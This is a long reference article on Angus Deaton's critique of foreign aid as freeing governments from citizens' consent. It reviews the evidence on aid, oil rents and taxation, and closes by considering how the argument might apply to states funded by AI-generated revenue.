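# Deaton's critique of foreign aid and its extension to states funded by AI revenue

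## Deaton's argument: aid frees governments from needing their citizens' consent

Deaton argues that large flows of aid harm poor countries by changing how their governments behave. A government funded by taxes has to keep taxpayers at least partly on its side, and aid greatly reduces that need. A government funded by aid can neglect its people, or prey on them, and still pay its soldiers and officials. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply the same reasoning to governments that may one day draw their revenue from AI systems and the companies that own them.

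Angus Deaton, an economist at Princeton University, won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 2015 for work on consumption, poverty and welfare. His book *The Great Escape* (2013) is mostly a history of how some societies got out of poverty and early death while others stayed behind. The argument about aid comes in the last chapter and is contested. A Brookings Institution commentary, *Angus Deaton, his Nobel Prize, and foreign aid*, praised the research behind the prize but called his opinions on aid "less well-grounded".

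### The fiscal contract and the rentier state

The argument rests on the older idea of a fiscal contract, an implicit exchange in which citizens pay taxes and the government gives them services and a say in return. In the best-known historical account, by the sociologist Charles Tilly, war pushed rulers toward this exchange. *The Political Economy of Natural Resources*, an article in *Social Research*, summarizes the reasoning. Rival states were in an increasingly expensive arms race, which rulers had to fund through taxes and borrowing. Lenders charged moderate interest only to states with secure revenue, so rulers who wanted to survive had reason to build states that could tax reliably.

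Deaton's *Weak States, Poor Countries* (Social Europe, 2015) describes how the contract works in a rich country. Americans complain about their governments, but they mostly pay their taxes, get roads, schools and courts in return, and can vote for other priorities. In much of Africa and Asia, the contract is often missing, and the police may extort money from the people they are supposed to protect.

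A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents and taxes its people little. Rent here means income from controlling something scarce, beyond the cost of keeping it in production. The classic case is oil sold abroad. The modern concept comes from the economist Hossein Mahdavy, who wrote about Iran and the Middle East in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed it in the 1980s. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) listed four features of such a state: rents dominate the economy, they come from abroad, only a few people produce them, and the government is the main recipient. Beblawi thought the foreign origin crucial because domestic rent, such as a landlord's, is paid out of other people's production and so requires a productive class, while rent from abroad can support an economy that has hardly any. In the Arab oil states of the time, oil provided more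 than 90 percent of budget revenue and employed 2 to 3 percent of the labor force.

Beblawi argues that citizens who pay almost no tax demand much less say in government, since they see a budget of benefits with no taxes to weigh against them. Luciani distinguishes productive states, which live off a domestic economy, from allocative states, which hand out income they receive from elsewhere. Beblawi's citizens stop making demands because the state looks after them, often rather well. Deaton's argument is similar, but in his version the ruler no longer needs to listen, whether or not citizens still make demands, and they may get nothing.

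The resource curse is the claim that resource wealth tends to worsen a country's growth, institutions or democracy, and the aid curse is the claim that large aid flows damage institutions in the same way. Malik (2017) argues for treating aid and the money that migrants send home as rents, like oil revenue.

### From the need for money to the need for consent

Any state needs money to hold its territory and keep its monopoly of violence, and beyond that to provide courts, public safety and defense. This premise is hardly in dispute. *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010) points out that scholars since Max Weber have treated the ability to raise revenue as a minimal requirement of modern statehood. Deaton's argument depends more on his next premise, that taxes are difficult to raise without the participation of the people who pay them.

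People who feel cheated can hide their income, produce less or take their goods elsewhere. Deaton (2015) discusses the example of Ghana's cocoa farmers in *On tyrannical experts and expert tyrants*, a review of a book by the economist William Easterly. Ghana's rulers in effect taxed the farmers heavily by paying them low official prices, until much of the crop disappeared or was smuggled out of the country. A return to sensible prices was then inevitable because hardly anyone was still paying the tax.

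If rulers need money and can get it only with some cooperation, taxpayers have power over them. In a democracy, voters use that power at elections, which Deaton likens to a project evaluation of what the government did with their money. Governments everywhere need funds, however, and he expects this to make even an autocrat attend to "at least some of the population". But the people whose cooperation an autocrat needs may be a few merchants or landowners, and he can consult them without giving the poor anything. Deaton concedes in the 2015 review that constraints on a government need not protect the poor, and notes that in polls two thirds or more of Americans say their government serves well-funded interests.

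Large amounts of aid remove citizens' hold over their government, because a government with enough money from abroad does not need to ask them for it. In Deaton's account, an African president with outside funding can govern through patronage or the army, beyond the control of parliament and the courts. Aid also weakens the state's ability to tax, because a government that does not depend on taxes has little reason to build a system for collecting them. Deaton considers this loss very serious because he sees courts that do not work, police who extort and children who die of preventable diseases as symptoms of states with too little capacity. In extreme cases, the aid is valuable enough that groups will fight a civil war to control it. He also counts the damage to democracy and civic participation as a harm in itself, in addition to any lost growth.

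### How much aid is a lot

This argument depends on aid being large. Official development assistance (ODA) is the standard measure of aid from governments and international bodies to poorer countries. In China, India and South Africa, it came to less than 0.5 percent of national income in the years before the book, and Deaton does not think it affected their institutions. In 36 of the 49 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, ODA had been worth 10 percent or more of national income for at least thirty years. Since ODA goes to governments, it was even larger relative to their budgets. In at least ten countries, including Ethiopia, Mali and Uganda, it exceeded 75 percent of government expenditure for several years running. The figure was about a half in Zambia and a quarter in Kenya. Governments also commit most of their spending in advance, so in the most dependent countries, nearly all the money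 they could still decide how to spend came from donors.

Deaton gives no cut-off between 0.5 and 10 percent, and other figures for a typical African country are lower than his. The economist Ravi Kanbur, who had worked for the World Bank in Ghana, wrote in *A Framework for Thinking Through Reduced Aid Dependence in Africa* (1999) that net aid of 5 to 10 percent of gross national product was "not uncommon". Mozambique was the extreme, with aid and debt relief worth around 60 percent of its economy in the early 1990s.

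The shares may well be smaller now. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, on July 1, 2025. Georgetown SFS's *The future of foreign aid* puts American aid after the closure at $13 billion, compared with a yearly average of $51.4 billion between 1946 and 2023. Donors worldwide cut about $30 billion in aid in 2025, according to *The End of Foreign Aid Is Not the End of Development* (2026).

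### Cotton and Mobutu

Deaton compares aid to commodity booms, which also let governments rule without their citizens' consent. In the mid-nineteenth century, Egypt and the American South were the world's main suppliers of cotton. Egypt's ruler, Muhammad Ali Pasha, paid the peasants who grew it a fraction of the world price and kept the rest. The American Civil War then reduced the South's supply, and the price of a hundredweight rose from $14.00 in 1860 to $33.25 in 1865. A successor, Isma'il Pasha, spent heavily, including on the Suez Canal, which Deaton grants was a useful investment. Even these prices could not cover his spending, so he borrowed abroad. By 1870 the price had fallen to $15.75, and riots, armed intervention and finally British occupation followed.

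Deaton compares aid to revenue from commodity exports, since both rise and fall for reasons unconnected with the country's own needs or politics. A war in America set the price of cotton, and the volume of aid has depended on donor countries' elections and budgets or on the Cold War. In both cases the government can spend the money without consulting its citizens.

Egypt is a slightly awkward example, though, because the peasants grew the cotton, so the money came from the ruler's own subjects. Egypt was not a rentier state by Beblawi's test, which requires that only a few people produce the rent. The ruler did not need his subjects' consent because he had an easy way to take their money. Deaton's other case, Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko, fits better. Foreign aid, driven by Cold War rivalry, kept the regime going. Most of the aid was spent on that, so little was left in Swiss accounts or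 anywhere else when the regime fell.

### Why donors do not take the taxpayers' place

One possible objection is that a government that depends on aid still answers to its donors, who might insist on an honest police force and a working parliament as taxpayers otherwise would.

Deaton's first reply is that the people who ultimately pay for aid never see what it does. Local people use the road or the clinic and can judge it, but voters in the donor country depend on reports from the agencies that disburse the money. Attention therefore shifts from what the aid achieves to how much a country gives. An official of a prominent aid charity once told Deaton that she spent most of her time on the West Coast of the United States, where several of the charity's largest donors lived.

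Donors also have trouble enforcing conditionality, which means making aid depend on what the receiving government does. Economists would call such conditions time-inconsistent because a donor wants to threaten a cut beforehand, but once the government has misbehaved, the cut no longer serves the donor's interests. Governments know this, so they ignore the threat.

In 1992, for example, Ghana's government broke the conditions it had agreed to for a World Bank loan by raising public-sector pay by 80 percent. Kanbur, the Bank's representative, was responsible for withholding the next installment, which was worth almost an eighth of the country's annual import bill. According to Deaton, many parties objected. Ghanaian and foreign contractors risked not being paid, suddenly stopping the money could have thrown the economy into chaos, and the aid agencies' own work depended on good relations with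 the government. The parties found a face-saving compromise and the loan went ahead.

Kanbur's later analysis supports much of this. Donor agencies reward their staff for transferring money in a form that auditors at home will accept. This produces many separate projects (405 in Mozambique's health ministry alone), whose managers answer to donors and hardly at all to their own government. Yet a sharp cut in aid would cause severe disruption, so neither donors nor recipient governments can easily end the arrangement.

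Even a determined donor has trouble enforcing conditions on aid. Because money is fungible, a government can promise to spend aid on health care, count clinics it would have built anyway, and use the money this frees for something else. Donors also compete. In an interview with the London School of Economics, Deaton said he would love conditionality if it could stick, but a government that cannot get money from the United States can try Germany, Britain, Australia or, in the end, China.

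Kenya shows the link between revenue and consent most clearly. Deaton writes that donors occasionally lost patience with the president's corruption and stopped the aid. Parliament then met to discuss how to raise the revenue the government needed. The donors, relieved, resumed the aid, and parliament closed until the next time. The pattern is suggestive, but he gives no dates or amounts, so it explains the mechanism better than it tests it. Mauritania is more ambiguous. Donors withdrew aid in the early 1990s over the president's repression, and political reforms began. The president then recognized Israel, regained the aid and canceled the reforms. Perhaps the reforms began because he needed taxpayers for a while. Or they may have been meant for the donors, in which case the donors' threat worked until they gave it up for something they wanted more.

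### A worked example

The following illustration is this reference's own and does not come from Deaton. Suppose that a government grants its citizens a say if

v × c × T > k

Here T is the tax the government collects from citizens, c is the share of that tax it would lose without their consent, v is the value it puts on an extra unit of revenue, and k is how much it loses by giving citizens a say. The left side is how much the government loses by ruling without consent.

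Suppose there is no aid and v = 1, c = 0.25, T = 80 and k = 10. If the government refused citizens a say, it would lose a quarter of its 80 in tax, or 20. That is more than 10, so it grants the say. Now suppose donors send 100. The government is much richer and cares less about each further unit, so suppose v falls to 0.4. The same lost tax is now worth only 0.4 × 20 = 8 to the government, which is less than 10, so it withdraws the say. Its tax income drops from 80 to 60, but with the aid it has 160 to spend, twice what it had before.

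Citizens keep their say as long as v stays above 0.5, so a little aid makes no difference. The other terms matter too. A ruler who can easily seize a crop, as in Egypt, has a low c and can ignore the growers even without aid. And if tax offices decay during the years of aid until T is only 40, ending the aid returns v to 1 but makes the left side exactly 10, which is not enough to restore the citizens' say.

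Donors could change the result. Suppose they would cut off all the aid with probability p if the government refused its citizens a say. By refusing, the government would then lose a further p × 100 units on average, each worth at least 0.4, and any p above 0.05 would make refusing the worse choice. With these numbers, the argument holds only if donors are very unlikely to carry out their threats, or if they care about something other than whether citizens have a say. The argument therefore depends heavily on cases like Ghana and Kenya.

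### The limits Deaton sets, and the help he favors

Deaton accepts that aid does good. It has provided roads, dams and clinics that would not otherwise exist, and he wants their benefits weighed against the political harm. Medicine is the hardest case for him. In the LSE interview he said that millions of people were alive because aid had paid for antiretrovirals, the drugs that suppress HIV, and that saving them might justify undermining a government. He is more critical in the 2015 review, where he argues that health aid saves lives now at the expense of lives later because it makes leaders less democratic. He suggests there that donors might promise HIV drugs for ten years and then phase them out, which could encourage citizens to press their own government. He does not estimate the later losses, which are much harder to count than the lives saved now.

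There is at least one encouraging precedent for announcing an end to aid. Kanbur cites a study of Taiwan, where the United States said in May 1964 that aid would stop after June 1965, and Taiwan's government responded by promoting exports and improving conditions for private investment. This is evidence of economic effort, but it provides little evidence about whether citizens gained a say in government.

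Deaton accepts that people in undemocratic countries sometimes do well. Child health improved greatly in China up to the mid-1970s, and more recently under authoritarian rulers in Ethiopia, Uganda and Rwanda. But he argues that such gains last only as long as the ruler stays interested in them.

Deaton is cautious about the statistics. Small countries that get a lot of aid tend to be less democratic, and both growth and democracy picked up in Africa after donors cut aid at the end of the Cold War. Deaton says this is what one would expect if aid undermined democracy, but that other explanations are possible. An obvious one is that the end of the Cold War changed African politics directly. Ravallion (2014) goes further in *On the role of aid in The great escape* and questions the aid curse itself. LSE's *How foreign aid shapes electoral behaviour* suggests that aid may help accountability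 where voters know who is responsible for the services it funds.

Deaton argues that aid harms the world's poor through its effect on their governments. He rejects the comparison with the familiar argument that welfare encourages bad habits and keeps people poor, because he says aid reaches the world's poor too rarely to have that effect.

If every adult in the rich countries gave about 15 US cents a day directly to poor people, nobody would have to live on less than a dollar a day. In *Weak States, Poor Countries*, Deaton grants that such transfers would probably have better immediate effects than aid to governments, but he does not consider them a solution, because poor people need a working state and foreigners cannot run their health services forever. He would rather have rich countries limit the arms trade, give technical advice that is not tied to aid, and develop drugs for diseases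 that rich people do not get. Ruderman (2016), in *Faculty Book*, a profile for Princeton's alumni magazine, adds more college scholarships for students from poor countries and an end to the US cotton subsidies that push down the price African growers receive. None of these measures gives a government a substitute for tax revenue, and Deaton told LSE that he does not count a malaria drug invented abroad as aid.

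## Evidence from aid, oil and taxation

Researchers have tested most steps in Deaton's mechanism separately. If he is right, large amounts of aid should worsen a country's institutions and weaken its government's effort to collect taxes. Oil income should also harm democracy, because it lets a ruler do without taxpayers. A related idea, closer to Beblawi's, is that people who pay tax demand more of their government than people who do not. The evidence on oil is probably the firmest. The evidence on aid is so contradictory that both sides can cite published regressions in their favor.

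### Aid and the quality of institutions

Bräutigam and Knack (2004), in *Foreign Aid, Institutions, and Governance in Sub-Saharan Africa*, compared 32 African countries between 1982 and 1997. They measured governance with a commercial risk-rating service's 18-point index of corruption, the rule of law and the quality of the bureaucracy. After controlling for political violence and growth in income and population, they found that governance got worse where aid was higher. In their main estimate, extra aid worth 12 percent of national income lowered a country's score by one point. A simpler regression gave a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The index reflects the opinions of raters who advise foreign investors, and it measures how well officials work more than whether citizens can punish them.

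In *The curse of aid*, Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2005) studied aid's effect on democracy in 108 countries from 1960 to 1999. Aid at the 75th percentile of their sample, roughly the level of Bolivia or Senegal, lowered a ten-point democracy score by between 0.6 and one point over five years. Oil revenue at its 75th percentile lowered the score by only 0.02, and they concluded that aid was the bigger curse. The comparison is slightly biased against aid, because few aid recipients have much oil.

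The long-run estimates are hard to believe. They imply that each percentage point of gross domestic product (GDP) received in aid lowered a country's democracy score by almost one point over the four decades. Mauritania, where aid averaged 12 percent of GDP, would then have lost more than 11 points on a ten-point scale. Aid may still reduce democracy, but the estimated effect is too large to be right for the heavily dependent countries that Deaton has in mind.

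Both studies must also account for reverse causation. Poor and violent countries tend to have bad institutions and to attract aid, so the two would go together even if aid did no harm. Bourguignon and Gunning (2016) describe the negative relationship between aid and institutional quality as running both ways. Donors can also make aid look more beneficial than it is by rewarding governments that are already improving.

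The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects how much aid a country gets but influences its institutions only through that aid. Bräutigam and Knack's instruments included colonial history, because some former colonies, such as Belgium's, received unusually large amounts of aid. Djankov and colleagues used a country's income, its population and signs of donors' strategic interest, such as whether it was in sub-Saharan Africa. If any of these affects institutions by another route, the method wrongly attributes that effect to aid. Income and colonial history could easily do so.

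Jones and Tarp (2015), in *Does foreign aid harm political institutions?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, using data on 104 countries from 1983 to 2010. They combined measures of democracy, the number of actors who can block a decision, limits on the executive, judicial independence and freedom from political terror. An increase in aid of one percentage point of GDP was associated with a tiny improvement in this combined measure, about 2 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely countries differ) in the following four years and 5 to 8 percent in the long run. The improvement came mainly from steady flows of governance aid, which supports public administration, civil society and human rights and made up about a tenth of total aid. Economic aid had no clear effect, and some estimates were negative.

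This study has its own weaknesses. Jones and Tarp measured the aid donors promised, which may differ from what they paid. Their instruments were weak, and they do not claim to have settled causation. When they compared only the change in aid with the change in institutions between the first and last years, the effect nearly disappeared. Donors also choose where to send governance aid, and they may well choose governments that have already begun to reform.

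The end of the Cold War may explain part of the disagreement. Bräutigam and Knack found a statistically clear effect only before 1990, while Jones and Tarp found the positive relationship more robust afterwards. Brookings lists several studies that link aid to democracy in the later period. In one, by Sarah Bermeo, aid from democratic donors after 1992 was associated with a higher chance of a democratic transition, while aid from undemocratic donors was not. Donors who no longer need a dictator as an ally can threaten more credibly to withdraw aid. But the timing cannot explain everything, because Djankov and colleagues found the same harm using only data from 1989 to 1999.

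The kind of aid seems at least as important. In a systematic review, *Does aid support democracy?*, Gisselquist, Niño-Zarazúa and Samarin concluded that aid meant to support democracy generally does. Gisselquist (2022) writes in *Aid's Impact on Democracy* that the effect of ordinary development aid is harder to document. Deaton's argument is about money that a ruler can use in place of taxes, and a ruler can hardly use a grant to train judges or election monitors that way. Deaton also expects harm only where aid is large, so an average effect across 104 countries, many of which receive little, is a poor test of his claim.

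Even the negative results do not confirm Deaton's mechanism, since aid can damage a government in other ways. Bräutigam and Knack describe a donor-funded project in Kenya that hired seven economists away from the civil service at $3,000 to $6,000 a month, when the government paid about $250. In Ghana, senior officials each spent as much as 44 weeks a year on donors' supervision missions. A government could lose its best administrators this way without becoming any less dependent on taxpayers.

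### Aid that never reaches the budget

Much ODA never passes through recipient governments' budgets, although Deaton treats it as money that goes to governments. In Tanzania, 70 percent of donor financing was missing from the 1996–97 budget. According to the Belfer Center's *Foreign Aid Looks Good, Now that it's Gone* (2025), only a fifth of American aid goes through foreign governments. A study that divides total ODA by GDP therefore overstates how much aid money a ruler controls, and by different amounts in different countries. Aid that bypasses the budget can still help a ruler indirectly, because money is fungible.

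Aid that bypasses the government may also weaken citizens' side of the fiscal contract. Belmonte, Bove and Di Salvatore (2025), in *Bad signals?*, matched the locations of World Bank projects with opinion surveys in 30 African countries. They compared people in regions with and without newly started projects, and people whom interviewers happened to reach just before and just after a project began.

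Belmonte and colleagues found that projects that provided public goods without involving the state reduced people's willingness to pay tax by about 35 percent of a standard deviation, while projects that involved the state had no such effect. The drop came from places where the state already delivered services and people thought it less corrupt. They infer that citizens see projects that bypass the state as a sign that it cannot do its job. However, they measured attitudes shortly after a project began, and people's survey answers may not match whether they actually pay tax.

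### Does aid reduce tax collection?

Bräutigam and Knack found that each additional percentage point of aid as a share of national income was associated with a fall of about a third of a percentage point in tax revenue as a share of GDP. But their sample had only 24 countries, so a single large outlier can dominate the result. Their data include an implausible fall in Sudan's tax revenue from 81 percent of GDP to 6.8 percent, when the average starting point was under 19 percent.

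Larger samples have not settled whether aid reduces tax revenue. Benedek, Crivelli and colleagues (2014), in *Foreign Aid and Revenue*, found a negative association across 118 countries between 1980 and 2009, though it had weakened as many governments tried harder to raise revenue. Clist (2014), in *Foreign Aid And Domestic Taxation*, could not reproduce a 2012 version of that work. Six countries in the regressions had no tax data in the file that Benedek and colleagues supplied. Benedek and colleagues had also combined several sources with different definitions. When a country's data switched source from one year to the next, the tax ratio moved by 4.9 percent on average, compared with 1.3 percent when the source stayed the same.

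Clist concluded that aid has a modest positive effect on tax revenue. Clist's first estimates used tax figures joined from different sources, one of which counts all government revenue, apparently including aid itself. This would make aid's effect on revenue look more positive than it is, which casts some doubt on those estimates, although tests on newer data also suggested a positive effect. Morrissey, Prichard and Torrance also found mostly positive effects, but these were weak and changed with the method. *The economics and politics of foreign aid and domestic resource mobilization* (2019) reports no consensus in the literature, with results that depend on the sample, the data and the statistical model.

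So aid probably does not reduce tax collection by much on average. This counts against Deaton's claim that aid weakens the state's ability to tax, but less against his claim about consent. As in the worked example above, a government with plenty of aid cares less about losing tax revenue, even if it still collects as much as before.

### Oil and democracy

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) is the best-known statistical test of the rentier argument. Using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, Ross found that states more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income, religion and other differences. The pattern held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil-rich governments tax little and spend freely, they can spend more on repression, and oil wealth does not bring the education and industrial work that usually accompany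 growth.

Ross's results have one main weakness, which is that they rely heavily on comparing different countries. Oil states may differ from others in ways that long predate the oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800. They tested whether relying more on resources made a country less democratic than it otherwise would have been. They found no such pattern, and some of their estimates suggested that resources helped democracy.

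Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that Haber and Menaldo's long time span mixed two eras. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled much of the oil in developing countries and kept a large part of the profit. Governments then nationalized the industry, and oil prices rose. Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered transitions to democracy only after this change. If they are right, their finding supports Deaton's mechanism, because oil should free a ruler from dependence on taxpayers only once the money reaches the treasury.

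Jones and Tarp found no harm from aid, but they did find that in recent decades exporters of oil and gas had political institutions roughly 60 to 80 percent of a standard deviation worse than otherwise similar countries. The evidence from Djankov and colleagues is weaker, because the effect of oil in their data disappeared when they used a different estimator or measured checks on government instead of democracy.

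Institutions that predate the discovery of oil seem to protect a country's democracy. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that those already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the familiar example of a state that was already democratic. David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Clark similarly found in 2014 that dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to democratize but had no appreciable effect on democracies. By contrast, Djankov and colleagues found that aid did the same harm in countries that began with above-average democracy scores.

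### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, quoted in The Intelligence Curse, shows that oil does not determine how a ruler treats the population. Both countries had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades.

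In Oman, public services expanded quickly under Sultan Qaboos. Child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang's small entourage kept the rents, and the state hardly existed outside the security services. Infant mortality there fell from 263 to 109 over the same years, and remained above the sub-Saharan average of 89. Eibl and Hertog call the Omani figures child mortality and the Equatorial Guinean figures infant mortality, so the levels may not be strictly comparable, but the gap is far too large for this difference to explain.

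Their explanation is that rulers want first to stay in power and second to get rich. Oil lowers the economic return on a healthy and educated population, which may also become politically troublesome. So by default they expect an oil-rich autocrat to share the money with a small circle. A ruler who faces a credible threat of revolt has reason to buy off many more people. Qaboos faced such a threat when he came to power in 1970, during a serious rebellion in Dhofar province.

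Two countries are too few to prove this, though Eibl and Hertog argue that it fits most of the Gulf monarchies. The case of Oman does show that a population can have leverage over its ruler without paying tax. Omanis got clinics and schools, but the Sultan still ruled as an autocrat. The case is therefore evidence against the prediction that rents lead to neglect, but much weaker evidence against the prediction that they let rulers govern without consent.

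### Do taxpayers demand more?

Experiments can avoid reverse causation, because the researcher decides who pays tax or who is prompted to think about it. Laura Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) describes an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, a district in Indonesia. An awareness campaign encouraged some of them to see the local budget as their own tax money and others to see it as a windfall. The first group did more to monitor the budget and was more willing to act against the incumbent. However, the campaign didn't change anyone's tax bill, so the experiment tested only the effect of thinking about taxes.

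Lucy Martin had people in Uganda play a game with real money. A leader divided a common fund, and a citizen could give up some money to punish a leader who kept too much. The fund came from a tax on the citizen's own money in some rounds and from outside in others. Citizens were more willing to punish when they had been taxed. Martin attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than failing to gain it. As is usual with laboratory games, the evidence is limited because punishing a real politician is riskier and takes many people.

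The most realistic test comes from Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied the city's first broad campaign to collect property tax, which sent collectors to some of 356 neighborhoods, chosen at random. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. People in the taxed neighborhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. Most residents still paid nothing, so the attempt to tax them may have mattered more than the payment. The campaign was also most people's first contact with the formal tax system, so an established tax might not have the same effect.

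Brandon de la Cuesta, Martin and two colleagues then reported six experiments in Ghana and Uganda in *Foreign aid, oil revenues, and political accountability* (2021). They compared how people responded to the misuse of tax, aid and oil money, and found that people demanded accountability roughly equally for all three. This result counts against rentier theory, which Martin's earlier game had supported.

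The results are consistent if people's reactions depend on whether they feel the money is theirs. Taking cash from someone's hand, or sending a collector to the door, creates that feeling strongly. A survey question that only names the money's source may not, especially if people already think of oil and aid as belonging to the nation. De la Cuesta and colleagues have developed an explanation of this kind. Alternatively, complaining in a survey may take so little effort that almost everyone does it, which would hide any difference.

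Deaton's argument can hold even if citizens demand as much from a government funded by aid or oil as from one funded by tax, because it says that a ruler who doesn't need their taxes will stop responding to their demands. None of these experiments tested how rulers respond, which would require changing how much a real government depends on tax and observing how it behaves. The cross-country studies try to estimate this effect without random assignment.

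### Deaton and his critics

In the Oxfam blog post *Why Angus Deaton is (mostly) wrong to attack aid*, Duncan Green (2014) suspected that aid does erode the social contract to some extent, but the only evidence Green found was contradictory regressions and appeals to theory. Green asked for serious country studies from after the Cold War. Green also put the burden of proof on those who want to cut aid, because vaccinations and teachers are concrete benefits while the institutional damage is "rather vague".

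In his reply in *Angus Deaton makes the case against aid* (2014), Deaton cited the large literature on the resource curse as evidence that rulers who need not raise revenue from their people often behave badly. He also cited detailed accounts of aid in Zaire, Kenya and Somalia. The comparison with oil is reasonable to the extent that aid works through the same mechanism, and work since 2014 has somewhat strengthened it. But aid differs from oil because donors can withdraw it and much of it never reaches the ruler. The evidence on oil makes Deaton's claim about aid more plausible but does not show how large the harm is.

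Deaton also defended his reading of the growth statistics, which show that countries that get more aid tend to grow more slowly. Defenders of aid answer that this is because donors help countries in trouble. They prefer studies that compare changes in growth with earlier changes in aid, which often find a benefit. Deaton replied that if donors do respond to bad years, these studies are biased in favor of aid. A bad year brings extra aid, growth then recovers by itself, and the aid appears to have worked. This is a good objection to some of the evidence for aid, but it does not show that aid did harm.

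Ravallion draws a conclusion more favorable to aid from the same kind of data. Brookings quotes him as saying that recent evidence is "more consistent with the claim that sustained aid commitment" helps growth over the longer term. He accepts that elites have sometimes captured aid but denies that this generally happens. He favors long-term support for institutions in fragile states. However, a country could grow while its government became less accountable.

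In *The Nobel Prize in Economics and the Dangers of Foreign Aid* (2015), Mushfiq Mobarak objected that Deaton relied on anecdotes. He pointed instead to a field experiment he and colleagues ran with 18,000 households in rural Bangladesh, where an outside donor paid for sanitation services in randomly chosen villages. Local politicians spent more time in those villages and tried to associate themselves with the program, and residents began to rate them more highly. When the team assigned subsidies by a public lottery, recipients gave politicians no extra credit. Residents also gave their leader no extra credit when they were told that the leader had not influenced the choice of villages.

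The experiment is careful, and it answers the charge that aid fools voters into rewarding bad leaders, but that charge is a smaller part of Deaton's argument than Mobarak suggests. The program gave the politicians no money and did not change how much any government depended on its taxpayers. Even well-informed citizens can have very little power over a president whose budget comes from abroad.

The aid cuts of 2025 might eventually provide a better test of Deaton's argument. There seems to be no first-hand evidence yet on whether they changed taxation or accountability in recipient countries, and it is unclear what Deaton thinks of them. The American cuts may be less informative than their size suggests, because most of that money never went through recipient governments.

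## How the argument changes when the revenue comes from AI

Aid and oil give a government money that it does not have to ask its citizens for, but those citizens can still work and pay tax. If AI systems did most of the work, they would provide the state's new revenue and also take away its old tax base. No state lives mainly on AI revenue yet, so the argument depends on an analogy with aid and oil and on a forecast about automation that may be wrong.

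### Who makes the argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments serve citizens largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They suspect that this dependence does more than elections to keep governments under citizens' control. As AI takes over what citizens contribute, governments could gradually stop serving citizens' interests without anyone planning it. A state funded by AI profits would have less reason to support skilled and inventive people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect democratic participation to weaken, as it does in rentier states.

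In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply similar reasoning to companies as well as states. They argue that both look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten their hold on power. Once AI replaces labor, the money no longer depends on people, and spending on them no longer brings a financial return. Parents may still want human teachers, for instance, but the state would have no financial reason to fund the schools.

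Neither work builds on Deaton. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beblawi and Luciani on rentier states, Tilly on war and taxation, and Margaret Levi on rulers' dependence on voluntary compliance, but not Deaton. Drago and Laine rely on resource-curse research by Terry Lynn Karl, Daron Acemoglu, Eibl and Hertog, and others, and their chapters on the curse and the social contract do not mention Deaton. The nearest link is in an online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, which quotes a passage by Karl that lists foreign aid among the kinds of revenue that shape a state's institutions. No published work seems to apply Deaton's argument to AI by name, so the comparison is this report's own.

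*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez 2026), a paper on taxing AI use, applies the rentier argument to states that would tax AI capital. It also says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Oman, whose example suggests that an AI-funded government might rule without its people's consent and still look after them.

### From automated work to a state that does not need taxpayers

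The argument begins with wages. Labor's share of income in the United States has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, despite earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it may compete with people at nearly every cognitive task, which would leave displaced workers with no better job to move into. Like Drago and Laine, they draw on simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In one scenario, wages grow for a while and then collapse before machines can do everything. In another, automation goes a long way and then stalls, and wages fall sharply but later recover.

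If labor's share does collapse, taxes on labor must follow. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, note that advanced economies rely on labor income as their main source of revenue, and that it may erode just when the need for redistribution is greatest. Irwin and colleagues reproduce their formula for the most a government could raise from it:

maximum labor tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

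Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labor base responds to tax. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the ceiling is about 46 percent of GDP when α is 0.4, close to the current US figure. The ceiling is under 10 percent when α is 0.9, and it approaches zero as α approaches 1.

More modest automation has different effects. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modeled the European Union with capital taking over another 5 percent of tasks in the market sector and 2.5 percent in public services. In their model, output grows by 12 percent. Wages rise if capital is plentiful but fall if the capital stock is fixed. Tax receipts grow more slowly than output because governments tax labor more heavily than capital. If public services keep up with demand, the deficit widens by nearly one percent of the economy.

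A government in this position collects more tax than before but is still short of money, which is almost the opposite of what happens in an oil boom. It has a strong reason to keep its taxpayers cooperative, so the early stages of automation could even strengthen the fiscal contract. The argument about AI revenue applies only if automation happens on a much larger scale.

The argument also depends on the state capturing the new income. Drago and Laine expect this to happen through corporate taxes, which made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. They think the curse will be taking hold when state budgets look more like Norway's, with about 30 percent from oil, or Saudi Arabia's, with 75 percent. They assume that states will tax AI companies more as the companies grow. The economist Kenneth Rogoff doubts this, because a shift from labor to capital tends to reduce tax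 receipts and capital income is getting harder to tax. Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* adds that some gains will reach consumers as lower prices or free services, which governments don't tax.

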